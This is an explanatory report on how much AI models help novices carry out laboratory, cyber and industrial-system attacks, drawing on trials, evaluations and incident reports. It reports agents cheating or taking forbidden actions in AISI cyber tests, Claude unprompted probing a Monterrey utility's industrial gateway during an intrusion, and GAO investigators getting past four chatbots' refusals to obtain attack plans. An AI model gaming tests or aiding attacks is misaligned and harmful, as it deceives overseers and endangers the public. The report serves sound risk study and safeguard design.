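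### How often to run such trials

In an essay for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, one of the Active Site researchers argues that trials like this should take place about every six months. A single trial cannot keep up with new models. Four leading models came out while this trial was running, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Regular trials could instead show whether the quicker tests, which developers can run on every model, still give useful information about real laboratory work.

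The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, more than the essay's estimate for building the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) but less than its figure for LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The researcher thinks skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so giving the same participants another model would be fairly cheap. Testing whether that model helped more than the others would still require enough people to compare them.

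Even a well-run trial may underestimate how much a model can help people outside it, who have longer to practise and may get tools that make the same model easier to use. The researcher therefore argues that such trials should not replace all other safety tests, and urges developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to build.

With trials only every six months, a model could also give dangerous help before anyone has measured it. The researcher considers this risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer hosts the model itself, because the developer can then tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. The plan doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

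## Novices, chatbots and agents in computer attacks

In the Active Site laboratory, most novices who began the lab work with a workable cloning plan still failed to carry it out. Breaking into a computer network has no equivalent manual step. The attacker types commands and reads the output, so somatic tacit knowledge hardly matters. But professionals know a great deal that beginners don't, and much of it is unwritten or scattered across old forum posts.

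If a program reports that a connection failed, for example, the address may be wrong, the service at the other end may have stopped, or a firewall may be in the way. An experienced administrator can often tell from small clues which to check first. Similarly, a tool published three years ago may no longer run because a component it relies on has changed, and someone who knows where to look may need to change only one line to fix it. Perhaps the hardest thing to learn is when to give up on a lead. Much of what looks promising in an unfamiliar network turns out to be useless, and a beginner can spend a day on something that a specialist would drop after ten minutes.

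### How keyboard work differs from bench work

Language models are well suited to supplying this know-how because the work is already text. A novice at a lab bench has to describe or photograph a problem, but a novice at a computer can paste in the whole error message without understanding any of it, which gives the model the same information an expert would have had.

Feedback is also much faster. Successful novices in the Active Site trial needed weeks for three or four attempts at cell culture, while someone at a keyboard can make as many in five minutes. Wrong advice therefore sets a novice back less than it does at the bench, since a bad command usually fails at once. On a monitored network, however, a failed attempt may raise an alarm.

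The biggest difference from biological attacks is that a model can do the work itself. An agent can type commands, read the results and try something else without a person relaying messages. In biological work, a model can only tell a person what to do, unless the laboratory is automated.

### Novices with chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI models help non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

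The participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system and retrieve hidden pieces of text. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a whole attack. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Most estimates of how much AI helped people complete whole chains were not statistically significant, either for novices or for participants with a technical background. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence of AI's effect. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

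An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial this small cannot estimate it closely. Even if all 157 people had been novices and about half had finished, the margin of error would have been about 16 points either way. With half as many novices, it would have been about 22. The difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices benefit more "limited". They note that a larger benefit for novices may fit a pattern from other studies, called skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers most.

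Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than they improved performance throughout. The figures may understate how much AI helped novices on later questions. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the AI group will include more of them at later questions, and their failures will hide some of the benefit. Onboarding could matter to defenders even if few novices finish, because people who would once have given up early may keep trying. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

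Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and the people who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it.

Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI reported that a model had refused to answer, and 40 per cent of these, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates how much the models helped while their safeguards were in place, and they might have helped more without them. But refusals probably don't fully explain why almost everyone failed the harder chains, since half of the AI group reported none.

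### Novices with ready-made code

A chatbot's user still has to turn its advice into something that works. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested how much further novices get when a model has written the code. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.

The researchers designed eight attack tasks that such a person might realistically try, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers then tested ten models. Most wrote functionally complete code. The models rarely refused, although they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation.

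In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with model-written code or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined separate results for each task, was less conclusive. It estimated that a random participant with the code would outperform one without it 59 per cent of the time, but the interval of 46 to 72 per cent included 50 per cent, the figure expected if the code made no difference.

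Weaker performers again seemed to gain most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, the lowest-ranked probably included some who had done unusually badly and would have caught up a little anyway.

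### From advising a person to doing the work

In 2026, RAND tested an agent on its own challenges, using Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved in eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security, and a person stepped in only occasionally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

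A chatbot's help depends on what the user does at each step. A novice has to ask a useful question, copy the command correctly, notice when something has gone wrong, and decide whether to trust the next suggestion. With an agent, the novice states a goal and the model does most of this, so the novice no longer needs the missing know-how and may finish without learning anything.

Small differences in the success rate at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A novice with a chatbot who completes each step 80 per cent of the time would finish 11 per cent of attempts, while an agent that completes each step 97 per cent of the time would finish 74 per cent. An agent can reach such a rate partly because it can retry quickly. A person who takes five minutes to run a command, report the result and get new advice can make 12 tries an hour. An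 agent that needs 20 seconds can make 180.

Agents may also shift more of the benefit to novices. If an agent does nearly everything, novices and technical users should succeed at about the same rate, so novices gain more because they would have done worse alone. The agent's score without a human user is then a rough estimate of what a novice could achieve with it, while a chatbot's score is a much poorer guide.

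### Whether the retest shows what novices can do

Researchers who already knew the challenges ran the agent in RAND's retest, and no novices took part. The researchers infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now get the same results, which is plausible because their prompts contained so little expertise. But small technical problems can still stop a beginner, who might wait an hour for a frozen program because it seems to be working, when an experienced user may notice the problem within a minute or two. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing the agent may daunt some people, but point out that chatbots can help with that. A new trial could test the inference by randomly assigning novices to work on these challenges with a chatbot, an agent or neither.

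Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* draws a less dramatic conclusion from the company's hacking competitions: AI "amplified prepared teams" but did not replace them. It also warns that entry-level users may lack the knowledge to check an AI model's output and the skill to direct the model. The company sells security training, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise human skill, and results from prepared teams are weak evidence about beginners. The warning is still reasonable for attacks that are longer or less predictable than RAND's challenges, because an agent is more likely to need direction in them.

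There is some evidence from real attacks. Zorz reports in *Low-skilled attacker used Claude and Codex AI agents to breach 14 companies* that researchers at OALABS traced the breaches to one person, who often gave the agents only vague instructions. This supports RAND's inference more directly than the retest does, because the attacker had little skill and the targets were real, but it is only one case. More broadly, Anthropic's analysis of actual misuse found that working across all the stages of an attack is no longer limited to the most technically sophisticated attackers.

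Between the trial and the retest, RAND switched to newer models and used them as agents instead of chatbots. Both changes probably helped. Agents could already solve simpler challenges quickly in 2025. That year, according to Anthropic, Claude took under an hour to solve nearly half of the challenges in a multi-day competition. AISI also raised one model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by giving it better tools and instructions.

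The models themselves were also improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, task length would have more than doubled in the six months between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. RAND could separate the two effects by running the older models as agents and giving people the newer ones as chatbots.

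Some of the times and costs in the retest may also be too low. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target. They treat this as a warning about companies that only partly repair a system after an attack, but it also made the second model's task easier.

Agents sometimes break the rules of a test too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's cyber test runs. An agent's score is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has checked how the agent got it.

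The most important limitation is that nobody defended RAND's targets, so the agent could fail any number of times without anyone noticing. The targets also had known weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They still think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

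Access to agents has also changed since the retest. Booz Allen, an American contractor that tests models' cyber abilities, says that every leading US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. These controls don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

### Agents alone on a simulated corporate network

RAND's challenges were short compared with an attack on a whole company. AISI built a longer exercise, The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. (AISI also has a simulated network with an industrial target.) AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the exercise as a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts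 with access to it.

In December 2025 AISI still reported that models struggled with multi-stage attacks. The table shows how quickly that changed. Zero Energy, in the last three rows, is a harder simulated company network that AISI built later.

| Network | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
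| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

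Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, got only halfway through The Last Ones on average. A likely reason is the attack's length. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert about three hours. Solving RAND's challenges therefore did not mean the same agent could take over a company network, even an undefended one.

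With only ten runs for each model, small differences in the table mean little. The two versions of Mythos Preview could easily have scored 3 and 6 by chance even if they were equally capable. The change over the year is larger and much clearer. By July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the exercise. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got about as far as Opus 4.5, which AISI says was released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

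AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Two did, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours reported in headlines, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent.

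The designers of The Last Ones built in a route for the attacker to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that Zero Energy has no such route, so the models had to find their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's account of how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and "built or repaired their own tools", behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier simulated networks. This goes beyond looking up fixes for familiar errors and is close to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues think takes people years to acquire in a laboratory.

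A configuration mistake made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers ran automated protection, but no security team was there to respond to an alarm. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users.

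These conditions favoured the models, but others may have held them back. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and says that a bigger budget, better tools or human direction could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports AISI's statement that a real attacker would still first have to get into the network, deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace any security team.

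Results from other testers suggest that defenders make a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94 per cent. But on tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, close to its predecessor's 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, although the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

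Booz Allen tested models on a defended corporate network and scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own reports. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee login. So a network's defenses do not always stop an agent that already has access.

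Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, says the Zero Energy result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. If he is right, a novice who could use such a model without its safeguards would depend more on finding a poorly defended target than on technical skill.

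## What attacks on industrial systems demand

An intruder who took over a water company's entire office network might have no effect on the water. That network holds email, bills and customer records. The pumps and valves depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes, which many companies keep at least partly separate from the office network. An attack on the office can still disrupt physical operations indirectly. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut its main fuel pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business computers. But an intruder who wants to cause physical harm directly normally has to reach the controllers and know what to change.

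Much of the know-how for breaking into office networks works at many companies, because they buy the same software. Know-how about industrial plants transfers less well. Two water treatment plants may use the same controllers but have different pipes, tanks and settings, and years of repairs that nobody added to the drawings. An intruder might see a list of numbered valves without knowing which ones matter.

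The people who run a plant also know how it normally behaves. If the level in a tank drops every morning at seven, when the town showers, an operator would ignore it, but might send a colleague to look at the tank if the same drop happened at three in the morning. Many plants also have safety devices that act automatically, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Some of these are purely mechanical, so nobody can switch them off over a network.

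Most of this is weak tacit knowledge, and if it was never shared outside the plant, a model cannot have learned it in training. A model might work out some of it from company documents, but no public study seems to have measured how much.

Cruder interference takes much less knowledge. In April 2025, intruders held a valve open at a Norwegian dam for about four hours. Nobody was hurt. Somebody who only wants to switch equipment on or off may need little more than access to a control screen. Causing lasting damage is much harder, because the intruder has to understand the process and get past both the operators and the safety systems.

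### How much preparation skilled teams needed

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The program changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators readings recorded during normal running. Its makers had to know how this type of centrifuge fails and what the operators would be watching. The security company Symantec estimated that the work could have taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Symantec later found an earlier version that had been in development in 2005.

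In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The attackers had been in the power companies' networks for about six months, but staff restored power within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A year later, the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that this second attack was also meant to disable protective equipment and cause lasting damage, but that the attackers' mistakes prevented this.

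As with the atomic bomb, nobody can say how much of the time these teams spent acquiring know-how, since attackers may spend months inside a network waiting for orders. They also had more ambitious aims than most criminals would. But if Slowik is right, a well-funded team that had already caused one blackout still failed at the part of the attack that most required understanding the grid's protection.

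### The Monterrey intrusion

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, which had recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, asked Dragos to help analyse this part of the campaign. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

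The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant's equipment and the office. Nobody had asked it to look for industrial systems, but it recognised what the gateway was for, judged it an important target and looked for a way in. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated login attempts. They all failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the plant's own systems.

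Claude did most of the technical work, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote a main program of 17,000 lines and kept revising it as parts failed. It also turned a basic tool for controlling compromised computers into a professional one within two days. The techniques were already public. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to write the tools from days or weeks to hours.

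| Stage of an attack on a plant | What happened at Monterrey |
|---|---|
| Entering the office network | The attacker succeeded |
| Exploring it and writing tools | Claude did most of the work |
| Recognising a link to the plant | Claude did this unprompted |
| Getting through that link | Claude tried and failed |
| Understanding the process well enough to cause harm | No evidence that the attacker got this far |

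The third stage is the most informative about tacit knowledge. A specialist would probably have recognised the gateway, but to someone who has worked only with office computers it might have looked like any other login page. The manufacturer's documentation explains what the product does, but it only helps an intruder who realises the product is worth looking up. Dragos found no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, so the model probably supplied the missing knowledge.

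But the attacker may not have been a novice. SecurityWeek reports that investigators have not identified the attacker or found a link to any known state or criminal group. A skilled hacker with no industrial experience would fit the evidence as well as a beginner would. It is also unknown whether the attacker would have noticed the gateway without AI. Dragos says that mapping a network like this by hand takes considerably longer. That is a reasonable professional judgement, but this one case can't confirm it because there is no comparable attack without AI to measure it against.

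The case also gives no evidence about whether Claude could have operated the plant. If one of the passwords had worked, the attacker might have been able to see readings and perhaps change some settings. Causing serious harm would still have required knowing what those settings did at this utility and how its staff and safety systems would react.

Dragos sells industrial security, including network monitoring, and one of its main conclusions is that companies should monitor their plant networks as well as try to keep intruders out. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a page promoting Dragos' full report, calls the incident the first documented AI-assisted attack on an operational technology environment, although the attacker apparently never got into one. Dragos is more careful in its blog post, where it says that current models give attackers no new industrial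 capabilities and that it has not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. These statements are more credible because a company selling protection has little reason to play down the threat.

Some secondary accounts give the wrong dates for the attack on the utility. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, dates it to between December 2025 and February 2026, the period of the whole campaign. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from a security information centre for the water sector, dates it to January, as Dragos does.

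### AISI's simulated industrial system

AISI has used a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower to test models on a later part of the attack chain than the Monterrey attacker reached. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute began building its own simulated networks because the usual capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

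Models completed Cooling Tower, the industrial exercise, later than The Last Ones, AISI's first simulated corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower when GPT-5.5 became the second to take over the corporate network. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*, AISI announced on 13 May 2026 that Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in about 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 on the corporate network. Tech Jack Solutions labels its figures provisional, but its corporate network figure matches the result for the later version of Mythos Preview.

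With only ten attempts at each, the gap between 6 and 3 successes is weak evidence that the industrial exercise was harder. Stronger evidence is that two models had completed the corporate exercise before any completed the industrial one. But the first reported successes on the two exercises were only about a month apart, so whatever made Cooling Tower harder delayed the models only briefly.

The results also don't show how well the models understood the industrial process. If a model gets stuck on ordinary computers and never reaches the controllers, its failure doesn't show how it would have handled them. A success is easier to interpret, but designers have to make a simulated plant simple enough to build and possible to attack. The model also starts afresh on each of its ten attempts. At a real plant, one bad command could trip a safety system and alert the staff, and the attacker might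 not get another attempt.

Written tests measure engineering knowledge more directly. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) describes a test in which the Electric Power Research Institute asked leading models questions that engineers, planners and other grid professionals should be able to answer. GPT-5 did best on difficult open-ended questions, but overall results were disappointing. Newer models would probably score higher. A high score would show that a model understands power systems in general, but the model still might not know how a particular company has set up its equipment or what its operators do when an alarm sounds.

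American researchers now have a more realistic way to test this. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a testbed for models and agents in power systems and operational technology. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. To measure plant-specific know-how, researchers would need to give a model an unfamiliar system with trained operators on duty, then compare its performance with and without that plant's documents.

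### The Accountability Office's test

An attacker can also damage the power grid physically, without touching its control systems. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four consumer chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, would help someone plan an attack. Its investigators randomly assigned two of them to an attack on the grid meant to cause economic harm and the other two to a mass-casualty attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, reports that all four produced information that could assist an attacker.

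Safeguards in all four chatbots hindered the investigators at first, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

GAO found the plans "largely viable", but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the agency was assessing whether the information could assist planning and did not claim that an attack would succeed. Investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but they changed some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that the experts GAO consulted thought the proposed grid attack would have an effect. Having some effect is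 much easier than causing a long or widespread blackout.

The answers also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the models in the grid scenario "had some hiccups", but described the other two as free of invented facts. This may be because planning a grid attack depends more on local details that models reproduce poorly. But each scenario used only two chatbots, so the difference could easily be due to the particular chatbots or to chance.

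MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A novice might not have known which answers to keep or what was missing. OpenAI objected that GAO's report did not always make clear which parts came from ChatGPT, and GAO referred the company to further details in the description of its methods.

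GAO had no control group, so the test did not measure uplift. GAO says the information was not new, but that the chatbots could combine it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had any advantage over ordinary internet searches. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. The 12-hour limit is therefore well supported, but the comparison with weeks or months is GAO's judgement.

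The test is much stronger evidence about safeguards. A single success shows that a determined user can get past a chatbot's refusals, and GAO succeeded with all four. Other protections did little to stop the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

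Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the chatbot versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four companies say they have since improved their safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, including refusals of the requests behind three ChatGPT responses that it agreed had fallen short of its policies. But the investigators had developed those requests by seeing how the older model responded. Someone trying to misuse Astra could adapt to its refusals in the same way, so rerunning old requests probably makes a new model look safer than it is.

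## From a measured uplift to the risk of an attack

GAO's investigators did not carry out the plans they got from the chatbots. To estimate the risk of a real attack, an analyst would have to combine the help a model gives at every step, then account for everything else an attacker needs and how many people would try.

### How gains at single steps combine

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a person working without a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the others, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 3.1 per cent (0.5⁵). A model that multiplies the success rate at one step by 1.4, from 50 to 70 per cent, raises the overall chance to 4.4 per cent. If it does so at all five steps, the overall chance is 16.8 per cent, more than five times the starting figure. A gain at each step that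 is too small for most trials to detect could therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

The ratio of 1.4 is close to the Active Site trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task, but the uncertainty in that estimate also compounds across the steps, so 16.8 per cent is not a reliable forecast. At the bottom of the estimate's interval, a ratio of 0.74, the attack would succeed only 0.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than without a model. At the top, every step would reach its ceiling of 100 per cent.

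The bigger problem is that real steps aren't independent. The table uses the same 50 and 70 per cent at each step, except where it gives another figure, and varies how the steps are related.

| Assumption | Whole attack succeeds without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try at each | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Independent steps, up to three tries at each | 51% | 87% | 1.7 |
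| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Four steps as before, but the fifth is impossible | 0% | 0% | – |

Skill usually carries over from one step to the next, because a careful person does well at most of them. In the extreme case in the third row, anyone who can do the first step can do them all. The starting rate is then much higher, and the model's gain doesn't compound across steps.

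The Active Site trial shows that multiplying the success rates for separate tasks can badly underestimate how many people will complete all of them. The control group succeeded at the three core tasks 55, 18 and 12 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts that 1.2 per cent of the group would complete all three, but 6.6 per cent did (5 of 76 people). For the AI group, the same method predicts 2.0 per cent, and the actual figure was 5.2. An analyst who had only the separate task results would also have wrongly expected the AI group to do much better than the control group.

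Retries also raise the starting rate and shrink the model's relative advantage. They help only if the person notices the failure and still has time and materials for another attempt. The second row of the table therefore overstates the chance of success for a beginner who spoils a sample without realising it.

One hard step can prevent an attack, however good the advice on the rest, but a little help with that step can greatly raise the chance of success. Someone with a 90 per cent chance at each of four steps and a 1 per cent chance at the fifth would succeed about 0.7 per cent of the time. A model that raised only the fifth step to 10 per cent would make success ten times as likely, while one that perfected the other four would make it only about 1.5 times as likely. An average across several tasks would not show this difference.

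For these reasons, the 16.8 per cent figure illustrates how gains can compound and is not an estimate of anyone's chance of success. A trial in which the same people attempt the whole sequence avoids most of the problem, but so few novices finish that the result is imprecise.

### Barriers that advice does not remove

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, regards information as only part of the problem. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site summarising a Guardian article, she says an attacker also needs practical experience, biological materials and specialist equipment, and must then test that the product works, produce it at scale and disperse it. A model can advise on all of these, but someone still has to obtain the materials and equipment.

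Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich quoted in the same article, considers access to materials one of the most important limits. He says any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium. The comparison probably overstates the barrier in biology, because few organisations handle enriched uranium, whereas universities, hospitals and companies buy biological supplies and equipment every day. How much protection this limit gives therefore depends largely on whether sellers check their customers.

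Laboratory trials leave most of these obstacles out, so Active Site's success rates apply only to people who already have a laboratory and materials.

Time matters partly because a longer project gives other people more chances to notice it. Suppose a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each month. It would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year undetected, but a 74 per cent chance of lasting six months. A model that halved the time needed would therefore help the attacker even if it did not improve the quality of the work, and a trial that counts only successes would not measure this benefit.

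AI can make a planned attack easier or harder to keep secret. Asking a chatbot is safer for an attacker than recruiting a specialist who might go to the police. But the company that runs the chatbot can keep records of the conversations and search them, which a textbook publisher cannot do with its readers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids both risks.

The total risk also depends on how many people try. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent and the number of serious attempts from five to ten, the expected number of successes rises fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.2. The change in the number of attempts is very hard to predict, because the extra attempts might come from people who would otherwise have done nothing, or only from people who would otherwise have used a gun or a bomb.

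In computer attacks, one person can try many targets, so the number of attempts can grow without any new attackers. With a 1 per cent chance of success at each of 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. The low-skilled attacker traced by OALABS breached 14 companies. Trying many targets helps much less against industrial plants because they differ so much from one another.

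### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories now order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence, instead of copying it from living things. A project that depends on such an order can proceed only if the company fills it, and better laboratory advice does not make that more likely.

Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a DNA company screens an order by comparing it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If the company finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack runs a DNA company and wants the law to require screening, which would also bind competitors that save money by skipping it. His main point, that one careless supplier can undo the work of all the others, is still convincing.

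Screening in the United States developed piecemeal, as companies and the federal government reacted to events. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Companies acted first, but the protocol many of them now share is based on federal guidance, as Gammack notes. Screening remained mostly voluntary for more than two decades. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that called for screening to be required by law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

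The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
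- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and their screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework relied mostly on companies to vouch for themselves.

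The duty to report suspicious orders makes it riskier to try again. A novice whose cells die can quietly start over, but a second suspicious order may lead to a second report to the authorities.

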